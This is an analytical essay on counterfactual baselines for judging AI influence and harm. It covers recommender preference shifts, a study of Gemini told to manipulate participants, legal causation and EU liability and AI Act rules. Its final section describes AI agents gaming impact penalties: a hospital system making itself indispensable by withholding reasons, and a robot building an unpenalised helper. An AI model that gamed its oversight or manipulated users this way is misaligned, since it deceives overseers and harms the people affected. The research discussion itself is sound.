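A random recommender still influences its users. Suppose 70 of every 100 videos uploaded to an app are about gambling. A random feed would then be mostly gambling videos, and the "natural" shift would be whatever effect those videos have on people. Compared with that baseline, a recommender that showed fewer gambling videos would appear to be manipulating its users. Random recommendations also moved people's tastes in the simulation, toward the side opposite the one the other recommenders favored.

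"No recommender" has to mean some default policy. A newest-first feed favors whoever posts most often, and a search box favors people who already know what they want. Deleting the app gives an absence baseline, which depends on what people would read or watch instead. Carroll and colleagues say they somewhat trust natural shifts, and they accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. The method could also miss harm that the random feed causes.

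### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent so that it gains nothing from changing people, rather than penalizing it for doing so.

The designer first identifies the *delicate state*, the part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Next the designer specifies a *natural distribution*, which describes how the delicate state would develop by default. It can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule about how such states usually change, or from freezing the state at its current value. The program then calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate state had followed the natural distribution, whatever the agent did:

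$$\text{ordinary reward: } U(a, Z_a) \qquad \text{path-specific reward: } U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here *a* is the action, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_a$ and $Z_{\bar a}$ are the delicate states that follow from each. The action can still earn reward through its other effects. Path-specific harm, which came up in the stolen golf clubs example, uses the same mathematics.

In their smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer holds the person's position fixed when calculating reward, the short path still counts as blocked after a push, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path because it responds to the actual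 state of the world.

An invented example shows what this method leaves out. An app shows Ana one video a day for two days and earns a point for each click. Each video is either about cooking or full of political outrage. She clicks on cooking with probability 0.6 and on outrage with probability 0.5, but seeing an outrage video on the first day raises her probability of clicking on outrage to 0.9. Ben is the same, except that he starts at 0.7 for outrage. In the natural distribution, both people's tastes stay as they were.

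| Expected clicks | Cooking both days | Outrage both days |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, ordinary reward | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Ana, path-specific reward | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Ben, ordinary reward | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Ben, path-specific reward | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Showing one video of each kind never scores highest. With the ordinary reward, the app shows Ana outrage because it will change her. The path-specific reward removes that incentive, so the app shows her cooking. But Ben gets outrage under both rewards because it already suits his taste, and he ends up as fond of it as Ana would have been under the ordinary reward. Carroll and colleagues' equally weighted objective doesn't protect him either, since it gives outrage 4.4 points and cooking 3.6.

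Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user whose most interesting content would also radicalize them. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do damage by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions, but they consider stability hard to prove.

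In the simulated recommender, users become more interested in whatever they see. All three natural distributions slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method also needs a good simulator, because experiments alone cannot establish the path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Nobody can run an experiment in which a user watches the videos while her tastes develop as if she hadn't.

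### Google DeepMind's flip cards

With real people, researchers can use a control group as the baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used one to test Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100, before and after learning more about it.

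The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal of changing their opinion and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive and wasn't instructed to manipulate. The control group read flip cards with arguments that also favored one side. The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned the other way switched to the promoted side.

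| Topic | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which compare how many people switched for each person who didn't, with the manipulative AI and with the cards. For investments, 327 people switched and 175 didn't with the manipulative AI, compared with 153 who switched and 282 who didn't with the cards, an odds ratio of 3.44. The odds ratio was 2.10 for policy and 1.42 for health.

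The effects on behavior were smaller. Participants who considered an investment could put a small bonus into their chosen strategy, and 62% did so after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 52% after the cards. The share who gave money to a campaign about the policy rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. The campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

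Because the assignment was random, the differences are good evidence that talking to these models changed more minds about policies and investments than reading the cards did. The cards were also one-sided, so hearing only one side can't alone explain the gap. But the conversations differed from the cards in length and amount of information, and they let people ask questions. The researchers suggest that talking may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. A model that gave balanced advice would have been a useful comparison, but they tried that only with simulated participants.

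The control group also didn't show how views shift naturally, because nobody simply waited or read balanced information. The cards were meant to persuade, so the odds ratios probably understate the AI's effect compared with no persuasion. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the others. If they had persuaded only 31% of people, as the policy cards did, the manipulative AI's odds ratio for health would have been about 2.7 instead of 1.4.

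Similarly, the study found that people in some countries changed their minds more often than people in others, with most of the difference between India and the other two countries. But that comparison combined all three groups, including people who read cards instead of talking to an AI, so it doesn't show that the AI had a larger effect in one country than another.

Comparing the two AI groups comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Yet the number of people who changed their minds didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change. So we can't treat the gap between the AI and the cards on policy questions as a measure of manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues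 sensibly call their outcome "persuasive efficacy".

### Honest advice changes decisions too

A pharmacist warns a customer that two medicines are dangerous together, and the customer puts one back. Another pharmacist falsely gives the same warning to every customer who picks up that medicine, because he earns more on a rival brand. Both pharmacists change what the customer buys, and by the same amount. Manipulation can also make no difference, if the customer was going to buy the rival brand anyway. A counterfactual therefore measures how much influence someone had, but we need something else to determine what kind of influence it was.

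Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Someone who doesn't notice an influence can't consent to it or resist it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail among manipulative tactics, and their targets often know what is being done to them. Covertness also applies to harmless recommenders, since few people understand how any recommender works.

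*Intent* distinguishes planning to change someone from doing so by accident. For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues take it to mean that a system reasons or plans about how its behavior serves some objective, without implying that it has a mind like ours. Drawing on earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, they suggest testing for this by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether its behavior changes too. If outrage videos stopped changing Ana's taste, the ordinary app would switch her to cooking, which suggests that it was showing them in order to change her. Ben would still get outrage videos. The distinction is useful, but a designer who knows what the videos do to Ben and shows them anyway is at least reckless, and some philosophers think recklessness is enough for manipulation.

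For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion gives people facts and arguments they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. This explains the difference between the two pharmacists if we count lying as bypassing reasoning. Selective honesty is harder to classify, because an assistant that mentions only true facts in favor of one pension fund leaves its user's reasoning intact and relies on it to persuade them.

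According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential philosophical account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. This account covers the pension fund case if the assistant's designer thinks people should weigh both sides, but *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the account fails too.

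These accounts don't require the manipulation to succeed. Akbulut and colleagues regard the attempt as a harm in itself, whereas the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Estimating the damage still requires a counterfactual, and the size of the damage matters because a guilt trip that changes nobody's mind seems less serious than one that changes an election.

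### Asking the person afterwards

Another possible baseline is the person's own later judgment. On this view, an influence is acceptable if she endorses it once she understands what happened. A man whose friend nagged him into seeing a doctor may be grateful, and a student may be glad that a teacher changed her politics. Researchers can ask the person instead of guessing what would have happened without the friend or the teacher.

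But the influence may have produced the endorsement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary long-term recommender's choices scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had given users, and −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. If those users could answer a survey, they would probably say they liked their feed. Nozick's rule for choosing between baselines has the same weakness, because it relies on the addict's preference for the usual sale even if the supplier got him addicted.

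We could tell the person exactly how the influence worked before asking whether she approves of it. That would expose many lies and hidden motives, but it wouldn't restore her old tastes. We could wait until she had spent time away from the system, but a lasting change would survive the wait. Or we could ask what she would have thought if nobody had influenced her. But someone who has never learned to enjoy opera may see no value in learning to, and it would be strange to conclude that good music teachers manipulate their pupils.

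A randomized trial could at least show how strongly a user's later endorsement supports the claim that the advice was good. Suppose an assistant steers half of its users towards a safe fund and half towards a risky one, chosen at random, and a year later 90% of each group say they are glad of the advice. For each fund, at most 10% of all users would not have been glad to be steered to it. At least 80% would therefore have been glad of either recommendation, so their approval is no evidence that the assistant recommended the right fund.

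## Baselines in legal tests

A court has to decide what would have happened to an injured person without the defendant's conduct, but it can't run a randomized trial on one person to find out. Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which the conduct did not cause the injury if the injury would have happened anyway.

The but-for test is incomplete until somebody says what the defendant would have done instead. "But for his driving" could mean that he drove carefully or that he stayed at home, and the two can give opposite answers.

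### The speeding driver

In a negligence case, someone claims that another person's carelessness injured her, and the court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done in his place. Suppose a driver is traveling at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone when a pedestrian steps out. He takes 1.5 seconds to react, and braking then slows the car by 7 meters per second every second.

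| Distance to the pedestrian | Driving at 70 km/h | Driving at 50 km/h | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 meters | Hits her at 70 km/h | Hits her at 50 km/h | No collision |
| 40 meters | Hits her at 54 km/h | Stops 5 meters short | No collision |

At 20 meters, he reaches her before he can brake, whether he is driving at 70 km/h or at the limit of 50. His driving caused the collision compared with staying at home, but courts compare it with driving at the limit, and on that comparison his speeding did not cause the collision. The pedestrian may still win part of her claim, because a car does more damage at the higher speed. If the slower impact would have broken her leg and the faster one paralyzed her, the speeding caused the difference between those injuries.

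An absence baseline would make people liable for accidents that no amount of care could have prevented. Suppose a careful driver with an expired license hits someone who falls in front of his car. Renewing his license would not have prevented the accident, but an absence baseline would still make him liable because the accident would not have happened if he had stayed at home.

A court also has to decide when the careful conduct begins, much as a designer chooses between initial and stepwise inaction. If the speeding driver had kept to the limit throughout a 5 km trip, he would have arrived 103 seconds later, after the pedestrian had gone. Speeding would then be a but-for cause of the collision even at 20 meters. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar in Pennsylvania, and the borough argued that the car would not have been under the tree if it had kept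 to a lawful speed. The court treated this as mere chance, since speeding doesn't make a tree more likely to fall on a streetcar.

### More likely than not

In common-law countries such as the US and England, a claimant normally has to show that careful conduct would *more likely than not* have prevented the injury. In Richens and colleagues' example, there is a 50% chance that a patient who died after treatment 2 would have lived without treatment, which just misses the threshold. But if a careful doctor would have given her treatment 1, the chance is 80% and her family could win.

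The threshold can also defeat every claim arising from a harm that certainly happened. In the invented hospital, 40 patients died. A family suing for negligence would compare this with how many would have died if the hospital had taken care, rather than with the 35 deaths without the system or the 70 with a silent one. A careful hospital might have installed the system but told staff to keep checking unflagged scans. Suppose 32 patients would then have died. Carelessness caused at least 8 deaths, but if nothing distinguishes those patients from the rest, each family can show only about a 20% chance that care would have saved their relative, so all 40 families would lose.

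Some US courts avoid this in medical cases by compensating for a lost chance. A patient who lost a 40% chance of survival then gets roughly 40% of the damages, whereas she would get nothing under the usual rule.

### Two fires and three polluters

Two people carelessly start fires. The fires merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. The house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so under the but-for test neither person caused the loss.

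The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, makes an exception for this. If several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. To judge one fire, a court ignores the other and applies the but-for test. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down doesn't count, because it would not have destroyed the house at the same time.

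Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AIs could miss joint harms because each made a similar assumption about the other. Courts avoid this problem by applying the exception alongside the ordinary but-for test, which keeps the other causes in place.

Neither comparison works when three factories each release one unit of a chemical into a lake and two units are enough to kill the fish. The fish would still have died if any one factory had released nothing, and that factory's unit would have been harmless without the other two.

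Richard Wright proposed a test for such cases in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, often called NESS, an act is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of actual conditions, meaning a set that is enough to produce the outcome. The first two factories' releases are together enough to kill the fish, but the second factory's release alone is not, so the first factory is a cause. The same reasoning shows that the other two factories are also causes. The baseline is the chosen set of actual conditions with one act removed, which may be quite different from what would have happened without that act.

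The *Restatement*'s comments treat the factories the same way. The *Restatement* also excludes liability for trivial contributions, because Wright's test can count them as causes. If a fourth factory releases 0.01 of a unit, that amount combines with one whole unit and 0.99 of another to make a set just large enough to cause the harm, and the 0.01 is necessary to that set.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court kept the usual baseline but required each hunter to prove that the pellet hadn't come from his gun.

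### Failing to act

A child drowns in a public pool while a lifeguard looks at her phone and 40 people walk past. The child would have lived if the lifeguard or any of the 40 had jumped in, so each failure to act passes the but-for test. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* also allows a failure to act to be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't. The other neighbors didn't water the plants either, so their inaction would pass the but-for test too, even though they had promised nothing.

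Courts narrow down which failures to act count by asking who had a duty to act. A passer-by in the US or England usually has no duty to rescue a stranger, but a lifeguard has a duty to swimmers and a parent has a duty to their child. The duty also determines the baseline. The court imagines that the lifeguard had watched the pool and responded as a competent lifeguard would, without assuming that the rescue would have succeeded.

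In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), an English doctor on duty refused to examine a night watchman who had unknowingly drunk tea containing arsenic. The man died, and the court found the doctor negligent. But it rejected the widow's claim because even with proper care her husband would probably not have received the antidote in time. The refusal would have appeared to cause his death if the court had used a baseline in which the doctor saved every patient.

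### How much the defendant owes

Once a claimant has shown that the defendant caused her injury, damages are meant to put her in the position she would have been in without the wrong. That position is rarely the same as the one she was in just before the wrong. For example, if an injury prevents a student from becoming a surgeon, damages can include the earnings she would have had as a surgeon.

Courts disagree about which later events belong in this baseline. In *Baker v. Willoughby* (1970), a driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The House of Lords, then the highest court for English civil cases, kept the driver liable for the original disability as if the shooting had not happened. Otherwise, the man might have gone without compensation for part of his loss, with the driver and the robber each blaming the other for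 it. In *Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1982), an employer's carelessness injured a man's back, and an unrelated spinal disease later left him unable to work. The House of Lords stopped the payments for lost earnings from the date when the disease would have ended his career anyway.

The baseline also depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 for an AI tool after the seller lies that it will save $50,000, and the tool turns out to be useless. If the seller guaranteed the savings in the contract, an English court would compare the firm's finances with what they would have been had the tool worked as promised, and award $50,000. In a claim for the lie, the court would compare them with what they would have been had the seller not lied. If the firm would have bought nothing without the lie, it would get back its $20,000.

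### A safer design

US courts often judge a product's design by comparing it with another design. Under the *Restatement* on product liability, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented or reduced her own injury.

For an AI system, the alternative design could be a different training method, a filter on its answers or a rule that transfers certain conversations to a person. Having no chatbot, or replacing an AI car with a human driver, doesn't count as an alternative design. An AI car that crashes less often than human drivers could still be defective if a practical software change would have prevented the crash in question.

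Engineers can sometimes test the alternative by replaying the input. If a car failed to brake for a cyclist, they can run new software on the recorded sensor data. A chatbot is harder to test this way because the user would have replied differently to a different answer. Engineers could show that a filter would have blocked the answer in 95 of 100 replays and still not know what the user would have done next. The alternative must also be reasonable overall, and a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice may also block useful advice.

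In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They asked the court to require safeguards, including ending conversations about self-harm. Their claim implies that he would have lived if OpenAI had designed the product more carefully.

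OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, which had directed him towards help more than 100 times. That history suggests he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that he would have died that April. The parents' design claim also depends on a different comparison, with what he would have done if ChatGPT had been safer. For that claim, the parents need evidence that OpenAI could have built the safeguards and that they would have changed what happened.

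### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers software and doesn't require claimants to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect, so a family can't win just by showing that newer scan-reading software would have found a missed tumor. Courts can, however, consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

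The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she presents a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and a court must make certain presumptions:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds required evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
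- It presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, despite disclosure, and shows that what she can't prove is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. According to the recitals to the European Union's directive, which explain its purpose, a product without legally required logging counts as breaking safety rules. This matters for AI because nobody can replay a decision without a record of the input. The recitals also state that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

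Suppose the court accepts that the AI system that missed the operable tumor was defective, and the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the patient would have lived if the system had found it. Under the ordinary rule in a country that requires a high degree of probability, his family would lose. If the court finds that the system's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, 60% may be enough for it to presume that the defect caused his death. The manufacturer could then try to show that the cancer had already spread. The presumptions leave the baseline unchanged, but they make the manufacturer bear more of the risk when nobody knows what would have happened.

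The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products mostly stay under the old rules, but an update or continued learning that substantially modifies an AI system can bring it under the new ones. Member states must pass national laws by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. It also found that Finland and Sweden planned easier tests than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

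The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of an unfair loan refusal, so claimants must rely on other laws for those. A separate AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while center-right members opposed more regulation.

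### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act contains an explicit counterfactual. It prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems that influence people in certain ways. The ban applies only if a system meets every part of the definition.

**"Subliminal", "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".** The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include techniques that a system learned but that nobody intended it to learn. They exclude incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm.

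**"The objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour".** Either an intention to distort people's behavior or an unintended effect can satisfy this part. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads some of them to exercise dangerously, although its provider meant to improve their health.

The Commission interprets **"appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision"** as substantially reducing someone's ability to decide freely and with the relevant information. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban even if it changes the decision. For example, the honest pharmacist's warning changes what his customer buys, but it helps her make an informed choice.

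The Act doesn't define "otherwise" in the phrase "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". In one passage, the Commission compares the person's decision with what she would have done without the manipulative techniques. In another, about deception, it compares the decision with what she would have done without the interaction with the AI system or the deceptive content.

The choice of baseline could decide a case. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiment, the AI told to manipulate changed about as many minds as the AI without those instructions, and both changed more than the flip cards did. The manipulative AI's effect is therefore small compared with the other AI but large compared with the cards. The first comparison fits the Act better, because the Act requires the changed decision to result from an impaired ability to choose. A person who changes her mind because the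 chatbot answered her questions well has not necessarily had that ability impaired.

**"Causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm.** The harm can be to the person or to somebody else. The Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm, and requires a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behavior to the harm. These requirements don't settle which baseline to measure the harm against. Suppose a chatbot manipulates a man into putting his savings into a fraudulent fund, but he would otherwise have lost the same amount in a different fraudulent fund. A strict but-for test would find no harm, even though the chatbot changed his decision. An authority could still reasonably say that the chatbot's technique is likely to harm other people.

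The Commission doesn't require proof that the technique has already changed anyone's behavior, only enough evidence that it is likely to. Authorities normally consider an average member of the targeted group, though they can examine the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalized. This lets them use experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues instead of working out how one user's life would have gone without a chatbot.

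Influence that builds up slowly is harder to detect. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from therapeutic chatbots that reinforce a user's distress through seemingly insignificant conversations. An authority that compares each message with no message may never find a changed decision. It would have to compare the whole relationship with one in which the chatbot didn't use the technique. The Act leaves room for this longer comparison, since the Commission recognizes that psychological harm can accumulate and gives the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent.

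The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The main amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the manipulation ban still applies.

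### The same words in consumer law

Much of this wording comes from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive traders. Its test also combines an impaired ability to make an informed decision with a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. The European Commission explains that an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It doesn't need a survey showing how many people would have chosen differently.

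Consumer law covers only decisions connected with buying and selling, but it doesn't require significant harm. Suppose an AI shopping assistant falsely tells customers that a $15 phone case is the last one in stock, and many buy it when they would otherwise have waited. The trader has probably broken consumer law, even if the customers like the case. The AI Act probably wouldn't prohibit the deception, because the harm is too small. If a chatbot deceives a user into abandoning essential medical treatment without selling him anything, the AI Act may apply even though this consumer law does not.

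The 2005 directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, whatever the consumer would otherwise have done. One is falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time. If a court treats "last one in stock" as that kind of claim, the phone-case trader might lose without any argument about a baseline.

### Baselines and burdens of proof

| Test | Baseline | Who must prove it |
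|---|---|---|
| But-for test in negligence | The defendant acting carefully | Usually the claimant, on the balance of probabilities |
| *Restatement* rule for several sufficient causes | A world without the other sufficient causes, in which the defendant also acts carefully | Usually the claimant |
| Wright's NESS test | A sufficient set of actual conditions with the defendant's act removed | Usually the claimant, where a court uses the test |
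| Omissions | The defendant doing what duty required | The claimant, who must also establish the duty |
| Damages in negligence | The claimant's position if the wrong had not happened | The claimant proves her loss |
| Reasonable alternative design | The same kind of product with a practical, safer design | The claimant under the *Restatement*; some states shift part of the burden |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A product with the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires | The claimant, helped by presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut |
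| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The decision people would have made without the technique, on the better reading | The enforcing authority, which can rely on likely effects |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The average consumer's decision without the unfair practice | Usually the authority or claimant; a likely effect is enough |

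## How a baseline can be gamed

People and AI systems being judged against a baseline often have some control over it, and can use that control to look better without improving the outcome. This is less of a risk in court, where an opponent can challenge each side's account of what would otherwise have happened. An AI agent penalized for departing from a baseline can change what would happen if it did nothing, or hand its work to something the penalty doesn't cover. People can also choose a baseline that makes their results look better, as some sellers of carbon credits have done.

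### When silence gets more dangerous

In the invented hospital, 40 patients died in the system's first year, and 70 would have died if it had flagged nothing. Suppose that over the next two years the system gets slightly worse, and the remaining radiologists lose practice because they rarely look closely at scans it hasn't flagged.

| Year | Actual deaths | If silent from the start of that year | If silent since installation | Without the system |
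|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| 2 | 42 | 90 | 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 44 | 110 | 70 | 35 |

The system saves 30 lives in the first year, 48 in the second and 66 in the third, compared with what would have happened if it had fallen silent at the start of each year. Its record on this baseline improves every year, while more patients die. It saves 30, 28 and 26 lives compared with having been silent since installation. Compared with never having been installed, it causes 5, 7 and 9 additional deaths.

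A hospital could come to depend on an AI system that flags patients without anyone planning it. But if the system is rewarded for the number of lives saved compared with what would happen if it stopped flagging patients now, it has an incentive to make itself indispensable. For example, it could withhold the reasons for its flags so that staff learn nothing from them.

To block this, the baseline must not depend on anything the agent has already done. For any two sequences of earlier actions, $a$ and $a'$, it has to be the same:

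$$b_t(a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = b_t(a'_0,\dots,a'_{t-1})$$

The starting state, initial inaction and absence baselines all meet this condition. The stepwise baseline doesn't, because it begins from a state that the agent's earlier actions produced. Krakovna's proposal to restart the inaction baseline after each reward fails for the same reason, and so does Turner's "dumber" policy if it takes over at every step.

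The condition has drawbacks. It rules out the baseline that removed the incentive for bad offsetting. It also makes the baseline harder to estimate, because someone has to model three years in a hypothetical hospital instead of the effect of one missing flag. And a baseline that meets the condition doesn't show the effect of switching the system off, which would cause about 66 more deaths in year 3. The hospital therefore needs a current baseline to plan the system's removal, as well as an independent one to judge the system.

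### A helper that does the work

Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent could escape a stepwise penalty altogether by building a second agent. In an invented example, a warehouse robot is penalized for its side effects. It builds a helper that pursues only deliveries, then chooses to do nothing (the no-op) at every later step. Because the robot's latest action is now always the no-op, the actual world and the baseline are identical, and the penalty is zero however many shelves the helper knocks over.

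In the comments, someone, probably Krakovna, replied that inaction rollouts are meant to deal with this and other delayed effects. If the helper would go on to do something the penalty covers, the robot incurs the penalty when it builds the helper.

Armstrong answers that the robot is penalized for building the helper only once. Suppose careful deliveries would add 1 point of penalty at each of 100 steps, while building the helper adds 30 points. Building the helper then brings a smaller total penalty than making the deliveries carefully, although doing nothing would bring a smaller one still. A designer who wants any deliveries has to set the penalty low enough for the robot to act, and the robot may then build the helper.

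The robot may avoid even the 30-point penalty, because many penalties refer to what *this agent* can do. Armstrong calls such measures indexical. If attainable utility includes the robot's own ability to press a red button, a helper that could also press it adds nothing to the penalty. The reply suggests side goals that any helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. Armstrong thinks a general solution would require defining a second agent, which he suspects is impossible. The reply answers that the program only has to recognize the starting state. That seems right, but permanently moving a box would also leave the starting state, so this side goal alone wouldn't distinguish building a dangerous helper from ordinary work.

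An agent can also reduce its penalties by building a helper, because the helper changes the baseline. On the winding road, an agent with a stepwise baseline and rollouts is penalized each time it turns the wheel, since doing nothing would lead to a crash. If it built a helper to steer, it could avoid further penalties, because doing nothing would no longer lead to a crash. The reply accepts that this is a general fault of inaction rollouts.

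An initial inaction baseline closes the loophole if the measure describes the world instead of the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, work this way because their values don't depend on who changed them. If the measure is indexical, meaning that it describes the agent's own abilities, the baseline closes the loophole only partly. A helper could gain abilities while holding the agent's at the baseline level. Hiding a *loss* of ability is harder, because the helper would have to restore the lost options. With this baseline, relative reachability, which counts losses, is therefore harder to game than attainable utility, which is partly meant to limit power.

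An impact penalty can also miss effects that are far from the agent. In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post (as Vika), Turner noted that attainable utility would never register the agent breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, because the vase has no bearing on what the agent can achieve. He considers it more urgent for such penalties to prevent dangerous gains in power, and thinks this is possible without teaching the agent which objects people value.

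### Paying to keep options closed

People sometimes restrict their own later choices to prevent something they might otherwise do, for example by giving a friend their car keys before a party. Armstrong's robot, however, is on its way to a blue button and blocks its path to a red one only to lower its penalty.

Some invented numbers show how a robot can reduce its penalty by making itself less capable. Suppose the red button is worth 1 point, and each step of distance multiplies that value by 0.9. The robot starts seven steps away, where its ability to collect the point is worth 0.48. On its way to the blue button it passes within three steps of the red one, where the ability is worth 0.73, and ends up seven steps away again. A stepwise penalty on all changes deducts 0.25 for the approach and 0.25 for the retreat. If the robot instead blocks itself from turning towards the red button for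 30 moves, its ability falls once, to 0.03, for a penalty of about 0.45. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, so its total penalty is about 0.05 points lower.

This is *dynamic inconsistency*, in which an agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. It can also occur with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, although with those the robot gains by keeping its abilities close to their original level. A baseline that doesn't depend on earlier actions therefore prevents the hospital problem but not this one, which comes from the deviation measure.

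Turner tried to repair attainable utility by replacing the side goals with the agent's own goal. The penalty would then register any useful power the agent gained. But it would miss harms that bring the agent no power, such as a chemical plant's controller poisoning a river. Armstrong also pointed out that an agent with a helper could still choose no-ops and incur no penalty, and that a helper is only one way for an agent to restrict itself. Turner largely agreed, but added that earlier objections to attainable utility had turned out to be fixable design flaws and that he would be surprised if this one proved fatal.

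These arguments come from theory and small gridworlds, and they don't show that a trained system would find such tricks. Helper agents are the more practical worry, because language-model agents already start other agents to do parts of a task. A penalty that covers only the first agent's actions would miss much of what the others do.

### Credits for waste gas and standing trees

The best evidence that people game baselines comes from carbon credits. A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another gas, that a project has kept out of the air. The number of credits is the difference between a baseline and actual emissions, so a seller can earn more by cutting emissions or by raising the baseline.

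HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that credited projects in developing countries, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. Michael Wara (2007), in *Is the global carbon market working?*, estimated that buyers would pay €4.7 billion for reductions that cost less than €100 million.

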